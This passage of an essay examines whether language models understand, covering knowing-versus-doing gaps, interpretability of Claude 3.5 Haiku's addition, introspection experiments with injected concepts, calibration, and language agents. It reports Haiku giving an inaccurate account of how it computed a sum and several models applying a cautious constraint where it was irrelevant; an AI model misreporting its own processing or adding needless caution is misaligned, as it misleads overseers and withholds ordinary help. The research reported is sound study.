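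Gemma2 27B's problem seems to be that it tries too few new buttons. When an outside rule made it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could mostly act on the information it had. Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller Gemma2 models by rewarding them for good results, and both made better choices. When they added a small reward for trying a new button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

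Larger and newer models also have a gap between what they state and what they do. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock of electronics for 26 weeks. Problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier kept arising, and the models could detect them only from noisy signs such as longer waits at the port. Each week, the models had to write down what they thought was happening before they could place an order.

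Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84 to 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their results varied much more. They scored from −0.23 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the score of a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs and 1 is the score of a program that uses them well. Two of the four did worse than the simple rule, although they identified problems slightly faster than the other two.

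During long disruptions, the models ran out of stock in 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, although Deb and Krishnan point out that models are more likely to notice a problem when it is severe. The two lowest-scoring models ran out least often, but they seem to have spent more on avoiding shortages than the shortages would have cost.

Some of this may not be a failure to act on knowledge. A model can know that the port is congested without knowing how much to order in response. Stopping orders until the congestion clears is an obvious response but a costly mistake, because goods ordered during the congestion arrive just as it ends. A model that makes this mistake understands what is wrong at the port but may not have worked out what to do. Gemma had worked out what to do, so its behaviour is better evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, even though it is a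 much weaker model.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models' reasoning mentioned the right next step but their decisions did not follow it in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of questions about cancer treatment, depending on the model. Often, the guidelines allowed several treatments, and the model listed an acceptable one but then asked for more information instead of choosing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap between reasoning and decisions, but only because it was more likely to choose something, and it often chose wrongly. So a small gap doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

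### Two routes to 95

A model can also get the right answer by a method other than the one it describes. Queloz and Beckmann recount how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway uses associations between similar sums and their answers to estimate that the total is about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total must end in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

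When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method that children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct explanation of how to add but an incorrect account of what the model had done. (Whether models can observe their own processing at all is a question for the next section.)

If a pupil gave this explanation, a teacher would expect her to be able to add 3,672 and 5,948 too, because the method she described works for numbers of any length. Haiku's explanation doesn't support that prediction. Haiku's ability to add longer numbers depends on how far its estimates and last-digit pathway extend, and the explanation contains no information about either.

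### How mechanisms combine and compete

The structure of a language model makes results like this less surprising. Each layer contains many components that work in parallel, and each component reads from the residual stream and adds its own contribution to it. If we ignore some rescaling, the final state is the initial state *h*₀ plus all these contributions, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. The model's score for a possible next word *w* is therefore also a sum:

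$$\text{score}(w) = u_w \cdot h_0 + \sum_i u_w \cdot c_i$$

where *u_w* is the direction that favours *w*. Suppose one reliable mechanism adds 2 to the score for "valid" and two crude ones each subtract 1.5. The total is −1, so the crude mechanisms win. No component has the job of checking which mechanism deserves to be believed.

Queloz and Beckmann compare this to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each day's jurors read the notes earlier jurors left and add their own. Some are experts and some judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury must eventually give one verdict. Queloz and Beckmann call such an arrangement *polyphonic*, because it has many voices.

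The mechanisms sometimes work together, as in Haiku's addition, and sometimes can replace one another. In GPT-2, an old, small language model, researchers searched twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone. They found several sets with little overlap, and even the connections that recurred were replaceable.

The mechanisms can also get in one another's way. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Kim, Valentino and colleagues, who found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is valid from its logical form. Other mechanisms respond to whether the argument's statements are believable. The model readily accepts that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. Both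 arguments are valid, but in the second case the mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh the circuit that has the right answer. (These particular examples aren't a perfect comparison, since the second argument also needs the assumption that apples exist.)

Rai and colleagues found the same kind of interference in a simpler task, closing the right number of parentheses, where unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When the researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. This is good evidence that the models already had the ability, because the researchers only strengthened existing mechanisms. From the original score alone, they would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

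Good results can be just as misleading. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on actors' names, some of which had appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Replacing a name often reversed the classification.

### The car wash again

Models have advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to a nearby car wash. *BrainBench* explains this error as a failure to activate knowledge that the models had. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this explanation in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, using 100 situations in which the obvious answer conflicts with an unstated requirement.

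They first checked whether models answer correctly because they recognise the requirement. For each situation, they wrote a second version in which the requirement no longer applied. At the car wash, for example, the person might only want to ask about prices, in which case walking is fine. Seven of the 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were 13 to 29 percentage points less accurate on the second version. These models tended to give the cautious answer whether or not there was a reason for it. Two other models were less accurate when the requirement applied.

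Asking models to think more carefully made this worse. Four standard instructions, such as telling a model to list the preconditions first, improved accuracy by an average of only 1 to 4 points when the requirement applied and lowered accuracy by about 40 points or more when it didn't. The instructions got the models to mention the requirement, and the models then applied it even where it was irrelevant.

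The researchers then used probes to predict, from the activations of two open models, whether the requirement applied. The probes were 94.5 per cent accurate in Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent accurate in GPT-OSS-20B. Next, the researchers inserted activations from a prompt that stated the requirement into each model while it processed a prompt that did not. In Qwen3-14B, this made the right answer about 600 times more probable relative to the wrong one, and had little effect when the requirement didn't apply. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect.

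Li and colleagues conclude that the models know the requirement but don't route this knowledge into their decisions. The result for Qwen3-14B supports this. They also call GPT-OSS-20B a textbook case of faulty routing, but by their own definition inserting the activations should have repaired such a fault, and it didn't. This leaves open whether GPT-OSS-20B had the knowledge. It may have had it, but the edit couldn't get it to the decision. Or the probe may have been detecting some difference in wording between the two versions, and the model had not recognised the requirement.

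Having information about a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will do well by using it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied open models playing games with hidden information. The models' activations represented the state of the game more accurately than their statements did, but these internal beliefs had only a weak effect on their moves. Beliefs written into the prompt had a stronger effect, though neither kind consistently led to better results.

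### Queloz and Beckmann's definition

Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding, which came up with the taxi network, is meant to suit systems like these. It starts from what they call *sound circuitry*, which is a combination of features, connections and circuits. It is sound for a task to the extent that it mirrors, and not by accident, the parts of the domain that matter for the task, and would reliably lead to correct answers if the model applied it and let it determine the output. In full, the definition requires sound circuitry to meet four conditions in a given case:

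1. *It is present.* Some sound circuitry for the task exists somewhere in the model.
2. *The case recruits it.* Otherwise it lies dormant. For example, Llama-3 has mechanisms for arithmetic that only respond to certain ranges of numbers.
3. *The model recruits it correctly.* The taxi network sometimes failed to do this on long rides.
4. *It controls the output.* Other mechanisms must not outweigh it, as they did with the parentheses.

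The circuitry can be a coalition, like Haiku's two pathways, and it can differ from one case to the next.

To say that a model understands a whole domain, we also have to specify a task and a range of cases, including the conditions under which the model works. A model that must answer immediately may be unable to use circuitry that would help it if it could write out its reasoning first.

This helps clarify the distinction between depth and hold. A model that always uses crude circuitry and a model that only sometimes uses excellent circuitry will both get some cases right and others wrong. They may get the same exam score, but the first has to learn more about the domain, while the second may only need further training in when to use what it has already learned.

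Some evidence suggests that such training can work. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Venhoff and colleagues on a model trained to reason and its *base model*, the model before that training. The trained model's reasoning used a few distinct moves, such as planning, checking and going back. The researchers found the activations for these moves in the base model too. They then trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and nudge the base model's activations towards it, which closed most of the gap between the two models. The base model could already make the moves but was bad at choosing when to make them.

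The car-wash results suggest that the third condition needs to be strict. A model that applies a requirement to every question will apply it correctly whenever it is relevant, so testing only those questions would make the model seem excellent at using it. To find out whether the model uses a rule correctly, we also need cases where it shouldn't apply the rule.

### Two mistakes about mechanisms

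Queloz and Beckmann describe two ways that someone who can look inside a model may still draw the wrong conclusion from what they find.

They call one the *localisation fallacy*. Suppose researchers find the 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add numbers, months and hours, and then find sums for which those neurons stay idle. They would commit the fallacy if they concluded from this alone that the model is no longer using sound circuitry and doesn't understand these sums, because it may have another sound way to add. The GPT-2 searches show that a network can have several ways to do the same thing, so the researchers would have to find out what the model was using instead.

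The other is the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, which is to conclude that a system lacks understanding because part of it uses a heuristic. If a teacher discovers that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less", she has good reason to doubt that he understands the problems. One of Haiku's pathways makes only a rough guess, but this doesn't justify the same doubt, because the guess is a necessary part of a method that gets the exact answer.

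These arguments are fallacious as proofs, but finding a crude mechanism is still evidence. The film-review model also used a crude shortcut, and there the suspicion was right. We can tell the two cases apart by testing each model on inputs where its shortcut gives the wrong answer. Haiku's second pathway corrects the rough guess of 92, whereas nothing in the film-review model reliably corrected the influence of an actor's name.

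### When does failure show a lack of understanding?

Linguists distinguish a speaker's *competence*, her knowledge of her language, from her *performance*, what she says. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence and end it ungrammatically without having forgotten any grammar. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models. As Queloz and Beckmann report, they warn against *anthropocentric bias*, which includes assuming that a model lacks an ability because it fails in circumstances where a person with that ability would succeed. The model may have the ability but fail because, for example, it had too little room to compute the answer.

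When a model gets something wrong, a defender of its understanding can say that the right circuitry was there but dormant or outvoted. This is a claim about mechanisms, so researchers can test it by intervening. Rai and colleagues amplified the reliable mechanisms and the failures disappeared. Li and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B and the failures remained, so they had much less reason to credit the model with hidden knowledge. Without such evidence, a defender could explain away any error, and claims about understanding would be impossible to refute.

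No such experiment settles the case of the rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has only the illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that it has more than an illusion, since it could explain the scheme and spot the error, and they prefer to call its understanding polyphonic. They admit that we can't tell from its answers alone whether the circuitry for *writing* rhymes was missing, dormant, misapplied or overridden.

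The formal definition of Potemkin understanding has a problem here because it assumes that a model has a single interpretation of each concept, *f*, which is either correct or not. If GPT-4o treats "soft" as a rhyme when it writes and as a non-rhyme when it judges, no single interpretation fits both. The researchers' consistency test suggests that this is common. In that case, it would be more accurate to say that GPT-4o grasped ABAB well enough to explain and judge it, but not to write it, than to say that it has the wrong interpretation.

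An explanation of why a poem doesn't rhyme is no use to someone who asked GPT-4o for an ABAB poem. But they could ask the model to check each line and rewrite the ones that fail, which would be pointless if it had no grasp of the scheme at all.

People fail in some of the same ways. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and we don't usually infer that they have no grasp of logic. They also overrate their own explanations, as Keil's work on helicopters and bicycles showed. The human brain, too, has several pathways for some abilities, so when an injury destroys one, another can take over. Neuroscientists call this *degeneracy*.

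People also have redundant mechanisms that occasionally conflict, so neither the redundancy nor the conflict can rule out understanding unless we are willing to say that people don't understand things either. People and current models differ in how well their abilities fit together. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always use it in a short poem. She can also notice when pieces of her knowledge don't fit and work on them until they do. Queloz and Beckmann think current models do this less reliably.

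### Must one grasp support every ability?

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) is more pessimistic about the same evidence. It argues that language models develop separate pathways for explaining a procedure and for carrying it out, that are not automatically connected, and compares this to neurological conditions in which parts of the brain fail to coordinate. On this view, the failures come from the models' structure. That may be true of particular failures, but the experiments by Schmied, Venhoff and their colleagues are evidence against a general structural limit, since further training or a simple controller improved coordination without a new architecture.

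Even if the pathways do remain separate, Queloz and Beckmann can still attribute understanding to the model, because they don't require one mechanism to support every ability. They attribute understanding one task at a time, and treat it as a separate question whether a model that understands how to explain something also understands how to do it.

This definition is sensible for someone deciding whether to trust one diagnosis. But when we ask whether the whole agent understands, we also want a correction made for one task to carry over to others. Imagine a greenhouse system with one accurate model of the soil for watering and another for writing reports. It meets the definition for both tasks but would fail the engineer's earlier test, because changing one model would leave the other as it was. It could pass without using a single mechanism for both tasks, provided that correcting one model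 also corrected the other.

We could test a language model in the same way by inventing a rhyme scheme. We would tell the model that the first line of a "lantern" poem rhymes with the fourth, then check that it can explain the rule, judge whether examples follow it, and write a lantern poem. Next we would tell it that the first line rhymes with the third instead, and see whether its poems change along with its explanation.

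## Does a system that monitors itself thereby understand?

GPT-4o recognized that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out", but only after researchers asked. If it had checked the line before moving on, it could have chosen another word. People who understand a subject often catch their own mistakes this way. An artificial agent that kept track of its own states and performance might therefore seem to understand a domain.

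### Monitoring and control

In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided a mind that regulates itself into two levels. The *object level* does the task, and the *meta-level* has a model of the object level. In *monitoring*, information flows from the object level to the meta-level. In *control*, the meta-level changes what the object level does. A student learning French monitors her memory when she judges that she will soon forget a word, and controls her memory when she studies it again.

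Monitoring can occur without control. If the student judges that she hasn't learned the material but goes to bed anyway, her judgement makes no difference to what she remembers. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that language models have this problem, because they may have signals about their own reliability and still not use them to choose actions. They also think that most language agents lack a meta-level that oversees the whole run, though an agent may retry a failed step.

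Several quite different loops count as self-monitoring:

- *Error correction*. The system compares a result with a target and adjusts what it does next.
- *Confidence*. The system estimates how likely its own answer is to be right.
- *Metarepresentation*. The system represents its own representations. For example, it might record that it takes the soil to be wet because of a sensor that has since failed.

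### The case for self-monitoring

Suppose the connected greenhouse records its forecasts and finds that they are usually wrong after heavy rain. It traces the errors to a drainage rule it learned in a dry spring, stops using the rule on wet days, and works out a better one. A system that can tell which parts of its knowledge are reliable can choose between them, check them and repair them.

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans proposed in his 2011 "radical plasticity thesis" that a brain continually learns to redescribe its own activity to itself, an idea that develops Karmiloff-Smith's representational redescription. A thermostat, by contrast, is sensitive to temperature but has no knowledge of that sensitivity. Cleeremans and his colleagues also built pairs of neural networks in which one network did a task and the other learned to bet on whether the first had got it right. He offers the thesis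 mainly as a theory of consciousness, but someone could extend it to understanding.

Mark Bickhard, another psychologist, also describes levels. In his view, to know something is to be able to interact with it successfully. A child at the first level can count her marbles correctly without knowing that she would get the same total whichever marble she started with. That fact is partly about her own counting, so to know it she needs a second-level system that interacts with the first as the first interacts with marbles. Bickhard and Robert Campbell argued that children develop one at about age four.

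Bickhard thinks the child already knows something at the first level, and that the second level gives her knowledge of a new subject, her own ways of dealing with marbles. So his theory gives no reason to think that content becomes understanding only when something monitors it. To support that claim, we need the extended version of Cleeremans's proposal, on which a system without redescription is merely sensitive to its surroundings.

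### The regress

A monitor's state is also a state of one part of the system, which is a problem for this proposal. Suppose the greenhouse has a state about the soil and a monitor that has a state about the soil state. So far, the monitor's state has only mechanism-level content, and we can ask whether that content belongs to the whole agent, as we did for the soil state.

Write *A(s)* for "the content of state *s* belongs to the whole agent". The proposal might be

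$$A(s) \iff \text{some state } m \text{ monitors } s \text{ and } A(m)$$

By this definition, *m* needs a monitor whose content also belongs to the whole agent, that monitor needs another, and so on without end. Letting two states monitor each other would stop the series, but it wouldn't explain how either state came to belong to the agent.

A defender could drop the requirement that *A(m)*, so that any monitor is enough. David Rosenthal takes a similar approach to consciousness. He explains a conscious state by a thought about that state, and holds that this thought need not itself be conscious. Dropping the requirement ends the regress, but it makes understanding far too easy.

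Consider a program that opens and closes a valve to keep soil at a target moisture:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + k\,(m^* - m_t)$$

Here *v* is how far the valve is open, *m* is the moisture reading, *m\** is the target and *k* is a constant. If the target is 30 per cent, the reading is 26 and *k* is 0.5, the program opens the valve by another 2 points. We can also have it store its recent errors, report its accuracy, and lower *k* when it keeps overshooting. It now monitors its own performance and uses the result to control what it does. But it has no information about roots, rain or drainage, and the same program could keep a fish tank warm if we connected it to a heater.

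Metarepresentation is not enough either. The display-only greenhouse could attach a note to every moisture reading, stating which sensor produced it and how likely it is to be accurate. These notes would correctly represent the greenhouse's own representations, but the watering would still run on a timer.

A system may need only a very simple mechanism to report accurately on itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state exceeds a threshold. This rule could reliably detect when researchers had tampered with a model, without representing the state as a state of the model.

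### What the loop does to first-order knowledge

A defender can reply that a self-monitoring loop produces understanding only when it improves the system's *first-order knowledge*, which is knowledge of its domain rather than of itself. The valve program has hardly any such knowledge to improve, and the notes in the display-only greenhouse change nothing. The greenhouse that repaired its drainage rule meets this condition.

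We can test this reply by imagining two identical greenhouses with the faulty rule. In one, the system repairs its own rule. In the other, an engineer reads the records overnight and makes the same change. In the morning, both systems use the same rule for forecasts, reports and watering, and give the same answers to what-if questions about drainage. It is hard to see why the first should understand drainage any better. Its loop caused the improvement, as the engineer did in the other greenhouse, but neither is part of what the system now understands.

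The two systems still differ, because if a drain clogs next month, only the first can find and correct the new error by itself. One might count this ability as part of understanding, but much useful self-checking just applies ordinary knowledge of a domain to one's own work. We would certainly think less of a mechanic who never noticed that her repairs had failed, but what she lacks is mostly knowledge of engines, such as what a healthy one sounds like. Similarly, GPT-4o needed knowledge of rhyme to detect that its line was wrong, and it could have checked someone else's line in the same way.

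### Privileged access

A separate question is whether current models can monitor themselves in a stronger sense. Models produce fluent descriptions of their own thoughts, but this fluency may come from the human writing about thoughts they were trained on. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of an addition described carrying the 1, although the model had used another method. Researchers therefore look for *privileged access*, which is information about a model that only that model can use.

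In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result. They trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, without first writing the answers out. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's answers from examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama, after the same amount of training on its own behaviour, predicted those answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. The method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

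Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by *self-simulation*, working out its answer internally and then reading off the second character. As Singh and colleagues point out, this would give the model access to its own processing without requiring it to represent that processing. Similarly, you can predict how you would finish a sentence just by finishing it in your head.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made a stricter comparison. The researchers measured the probabilities that 21 open models gave to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then asked the models questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random start. The researchers found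 no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. On the grammar questions, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although the models answered most of the questions correctly.

Llama's advantage in the earlier study may therefore have come partly from comparing two very different models. But Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't show that models can't learn to do so.

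### Injecting a thought

The best-known tests avoid comparing models by changing a model's internal state and asking about the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a direction, *v*, which he added to the model's activations, *h*, at one layer:

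$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *α* sets the strength. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one, and if so, what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected thought in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the injected word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own writing. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In some failures, the concept affected the model's answer even though the model didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

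Another experiment came closer to self-monitoring with a practical use. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its judgement depended on its earlier internal states as well as the text.

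Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, rather than come from the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own. The experiments give good evidence for the first three requirements, but he says they don't directly demonstrate the fourth.

Later studies suggest that a model can detect a change without identifying what has changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 per cent of injections at its best layer, but it identified the concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. It also sometimes accepted absurd suggestions. In 29 per cent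 of trials at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands.

To test whether models were detecting an injection or only an unusual state, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials, even when told to distinguish the two cases. We would expect this error from something like the threshold rule.

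The mechanism seems to be more complicated than a threshold. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in the open model Gemma3-27B to two groups of features. One group responds to disturbances in many different directions and suppresses the other, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". Other features, later in the network, identify the concept. The base model lacks this circuit and claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In another open model, the ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise found that separate components affect whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred.

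Prompting greatly affects detection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Poor self-monitoring can also make a system worse at describing the world. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a model that accepts pictures as well as text. When given a plain grey image, the model correctly reported an injected concept as a thought in 34.7 per cent of trials. Once its middle layers had taken in information from a real photograph, that rate fell below 3 per cent, and in 69 to 77 per cent of trials the model reported the concept as something visible in the photograph.

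### The missing path to a report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight smaller open models. He altered part of a model's computation in some runs and nothing in others, then asked whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_1 > g_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_1 = g_0)$$

where *g₁* is how strongly the model reports a change in an altered run and *g₀* is the same for an unaltered one. A perfect detector scores 1. A model that always says "yes" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The models scored about 0.5007.

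Probes could tell the altered runs from the others with 75 to 95.8 per cent accuracy in the two models where Ferrara tested this, so the information was present in those models. A model fine-tuned to report such changes got all 200 of its test cases right, including changes in directions it had not met in training. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, far fewer than Lederman and Mahowald's, and he used different interventions, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

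The fine-tuned model detects changes in its own activations almost perfectly, which is one kind of self-monitoring. But the fine-tuning gave it no new information about bread, diseases or anything else outside itself, and no new way to combine what it already knew about them. If it didn't understand preeclampsia before, this new ability gives us no reason to think it does now.

### Knowing when you are right

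Confidence seems more closely connected to understanding than the detection of injected thoughts, because it concerns the system's answers about its domain. A system is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Suppose a program for diagnosing plant diseases gets 70 of 100 cases right. If it gives a confidence of 70 per cent every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it passes 40 cases chosen at random to an expert who is always right, we can expect 82 correct diagnoses in total. Now suppose the program gives a confidence of 95 per cent in 60 cases, of which 57 are right, and 32.5 per cent in the other 40, of which 13 are right. It is still perfectly calibrated, but passing the 40 low-confidence cases to the expert now gives 97 correct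 diagnoses.

This is a great improvement for the grower, but the program understands plant diseases no better than before. Its confidence might not even be about the program itself. It could be lower whenever a photograph is blurred, which is a fact about the photograph. Singh and colleagues note that confidence can track accuracy in this way, using only evidence about the task.

Upreti and colleagues describe current models' record as mixed. The models' stated confidence correlates with whether they are right. But MIRROR, a test of sixteen models from eight laboratories, found that the models' knowledge of their own abilities often did not transfer to new domains or change after feedback. The models also failed to predict their performance on tasks that combined several abilities.

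Sometimes a model's confidence carries information that its answers do not. One model Ferrara tested, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer when he asked whether its computation had changed. But it was less confident in that answer when he had changed it, and its confidence alone scored 0.647. This is monitoring without control, since the difference in confidence did not affect the model's answer.

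### Choosing the next move

Control, on the other hand, can improve a model's answers considerably, as the experiment with a selector of reasoning moves showed. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used the selector to find out whether a reasoning model's training had taught it new moves or only when to use those its base model already had. Their method had three steps:

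1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's written work into 5 to 15 kinds of move, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal, using a small sparse autoencoder.
2. For each kind of move, they looked for a direction that would make the base model do it.
3. They let the base model write an answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next word, the autoencoder read the reasoning model's activations and selected a move, and they steered the base model towards it.

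The results depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. For four models trained with rewards for their own answers, the selector closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average, while steering only about 5 to 12 per cent of the words. For four others trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, it closed only 11 per cent. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved with the largest base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

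| How the reasoning model trained | Problems | Base model | Base model with selector | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | School (GSM8K) | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Rewards | Competition (MATH500) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Imitation | School (GSM8K) | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| Imitation | Competition (MATH500) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Choosing the right move mattered. In two of the reward-trained pairs, steering towards a random move closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap, compared with about 77 per cent for the full method. Steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did with no steering.

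Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training with rewards mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while imitation also teaches new moves. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right directions for the models trained by imitation. For the models trained with rewards, there is good evidence that control over existing abilities made most of the difference. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the selector improved the base model's hold on mathematics more than its depth.

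Self-representation may still have played a part. The selector only has to choose one of a few moves, but it gets its information from a complete reasoning model running alongside the base model. That model may represent facts about its own progress, such as that the last step looks wrong, and going back is useful only if something has registered that the current approach is failing. Checking a result is also a form of monitoring, and the base model could already do it. So the experiment shows that good control can raise performance a great deal, but not that good control is possible without self-monitoring. A better test would be to remove whatever represents the reasoning model's own progress and see whether the selector still chooses well.

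### Sufficient, necessary or neither?

Self-monitoring is not *sufficient* for understanding a domain. A system can track its errors, estimate its reliability and detect changes to its own activations, yet have little knowledge of the domain or be unable to use the knowledge it has. Self-monitoring can fall short even when the domain is the system itself. Qwen3-235B could often detect that something in its processing had changed, but then wrongly identified the change as "apple", which shows little understanding of that processing.

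Whether self-monitoring is necessary depends on what we want the understanding for, but it doesn't seem necessary for understanding a particular case. Haiku added 36 and 59 by a sound method while giving a false account of it, and people speak grammatically without knowing how they do it. Queloz and Beckmann's definition doesn't require a monitor either, and the jury in their analogy has no presiding juror. A system can recruit the right circuit without representing the circuit or what it is good for, because a circuit can become active when the input matches it, as the preeclampsia feature does when a prompt describes the symptoms.

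Some monitoring is probably necessary in practice for an agent that works alone for a long time in a changing domain. The grower's system may understand the soil well when she leaves for two weeks. But if a drain clogs on the third day and the system never compares its forecasts with what happened, it will keep watering according to how the soil used to drain.

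## Do added memory, planning and tools make a model an agent that understands?

A language model by itself can't watch for a clogged drain, because it keeps nothing after it finishes a text. Developers therefore run the model in a loop, with ordinary software that gives it a memory, tools and ways to act. The model and this software together are called a *language agent*, and the software is called the *harness*.

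### The agent loop

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe an early example that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, and each starts with a short biography that gives its job, relationships and goals. The loop has five steps:

1. *Observe.* The software describes what is happening near the agent in ordinary sentences and adds them to a file, the memory stream.
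2. *Retrieve.* The file soon becomes long, so the language model, GPT-3.5, rates how important each memory is and picks out those that bear on the present situation.
3. *Plan.* The model draws general conclusions from these memories, for example about the agent's relationships, and writes a plan for the day.
4. *Act.* The agent states in words what it does, and the simulation carries it out.
5. *Record.* The conclusions and plans join the observations in the memory stream, and the loop starts again. If something unexpected happens, the agent can revise its plan.

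Added memory, planning and tools connect things that a single pass through a model leaves separate. Suppose a greenhouse agent records on Monday that bed 3 held water after rain. On Thursday, that sentence can affect the watering plan, the weekly report and the answer to a grower's question, because all three processes read from the same file. Once the agent retrieves the sentence, the model has it in context and can readily combine it with other facts. The agent also opens the valves itself, so the file comes to include the results of the agent's own interventions.

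An agent may fail to use what it has stored. If it searches its file for "yellow leaves on tomatoes", it may not find a sentence about water in bed 3, and that sentence will then have no effect on what it does. Upreti and colleagues allow for this in their definition of an agent's world model, which includes a record only if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions.

### Do language agents have beliefs and desires?

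Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that added memory, planning and tools do make a model an agent that understands, as a step towards the claim that some AI systems have wellbeing. The best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the agent's memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there about what the agent wants. One Smallville agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

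The argument goes through the main theories of belief and desire:

- On Robert Stalnaker's theory, an agent believes something if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if that thing were true. The party planner seems to have such tendencies.
- Dennett counts as a believer any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as rational. Without the goal of a party, it would be hard to explain why the planner had all those conversations.
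- Fodor requires internal states that have content and cause behaviour, in roughly the way that common sense says beliefs and desires do. The stored sentences are states of this kind, and they are even in English.

Other theories of belief are less favourable to artificial agents. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief also involves tendencies to have conscious experiences, so an unconscious agent could be at most a borderline believer. Some functionalists define belief by its role in human psychology, and they may deny that a system that works so differently has beliefs.

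If the argument succeeds, doubt about whether an artificial agent has beliefs is no longer an obstacle to saying that it knows things. The argument doesn't show that the agent understands, because the trainee nurse also believed everything in her textbook chapter without understanding it.

### Unstable guidance and borrowed links

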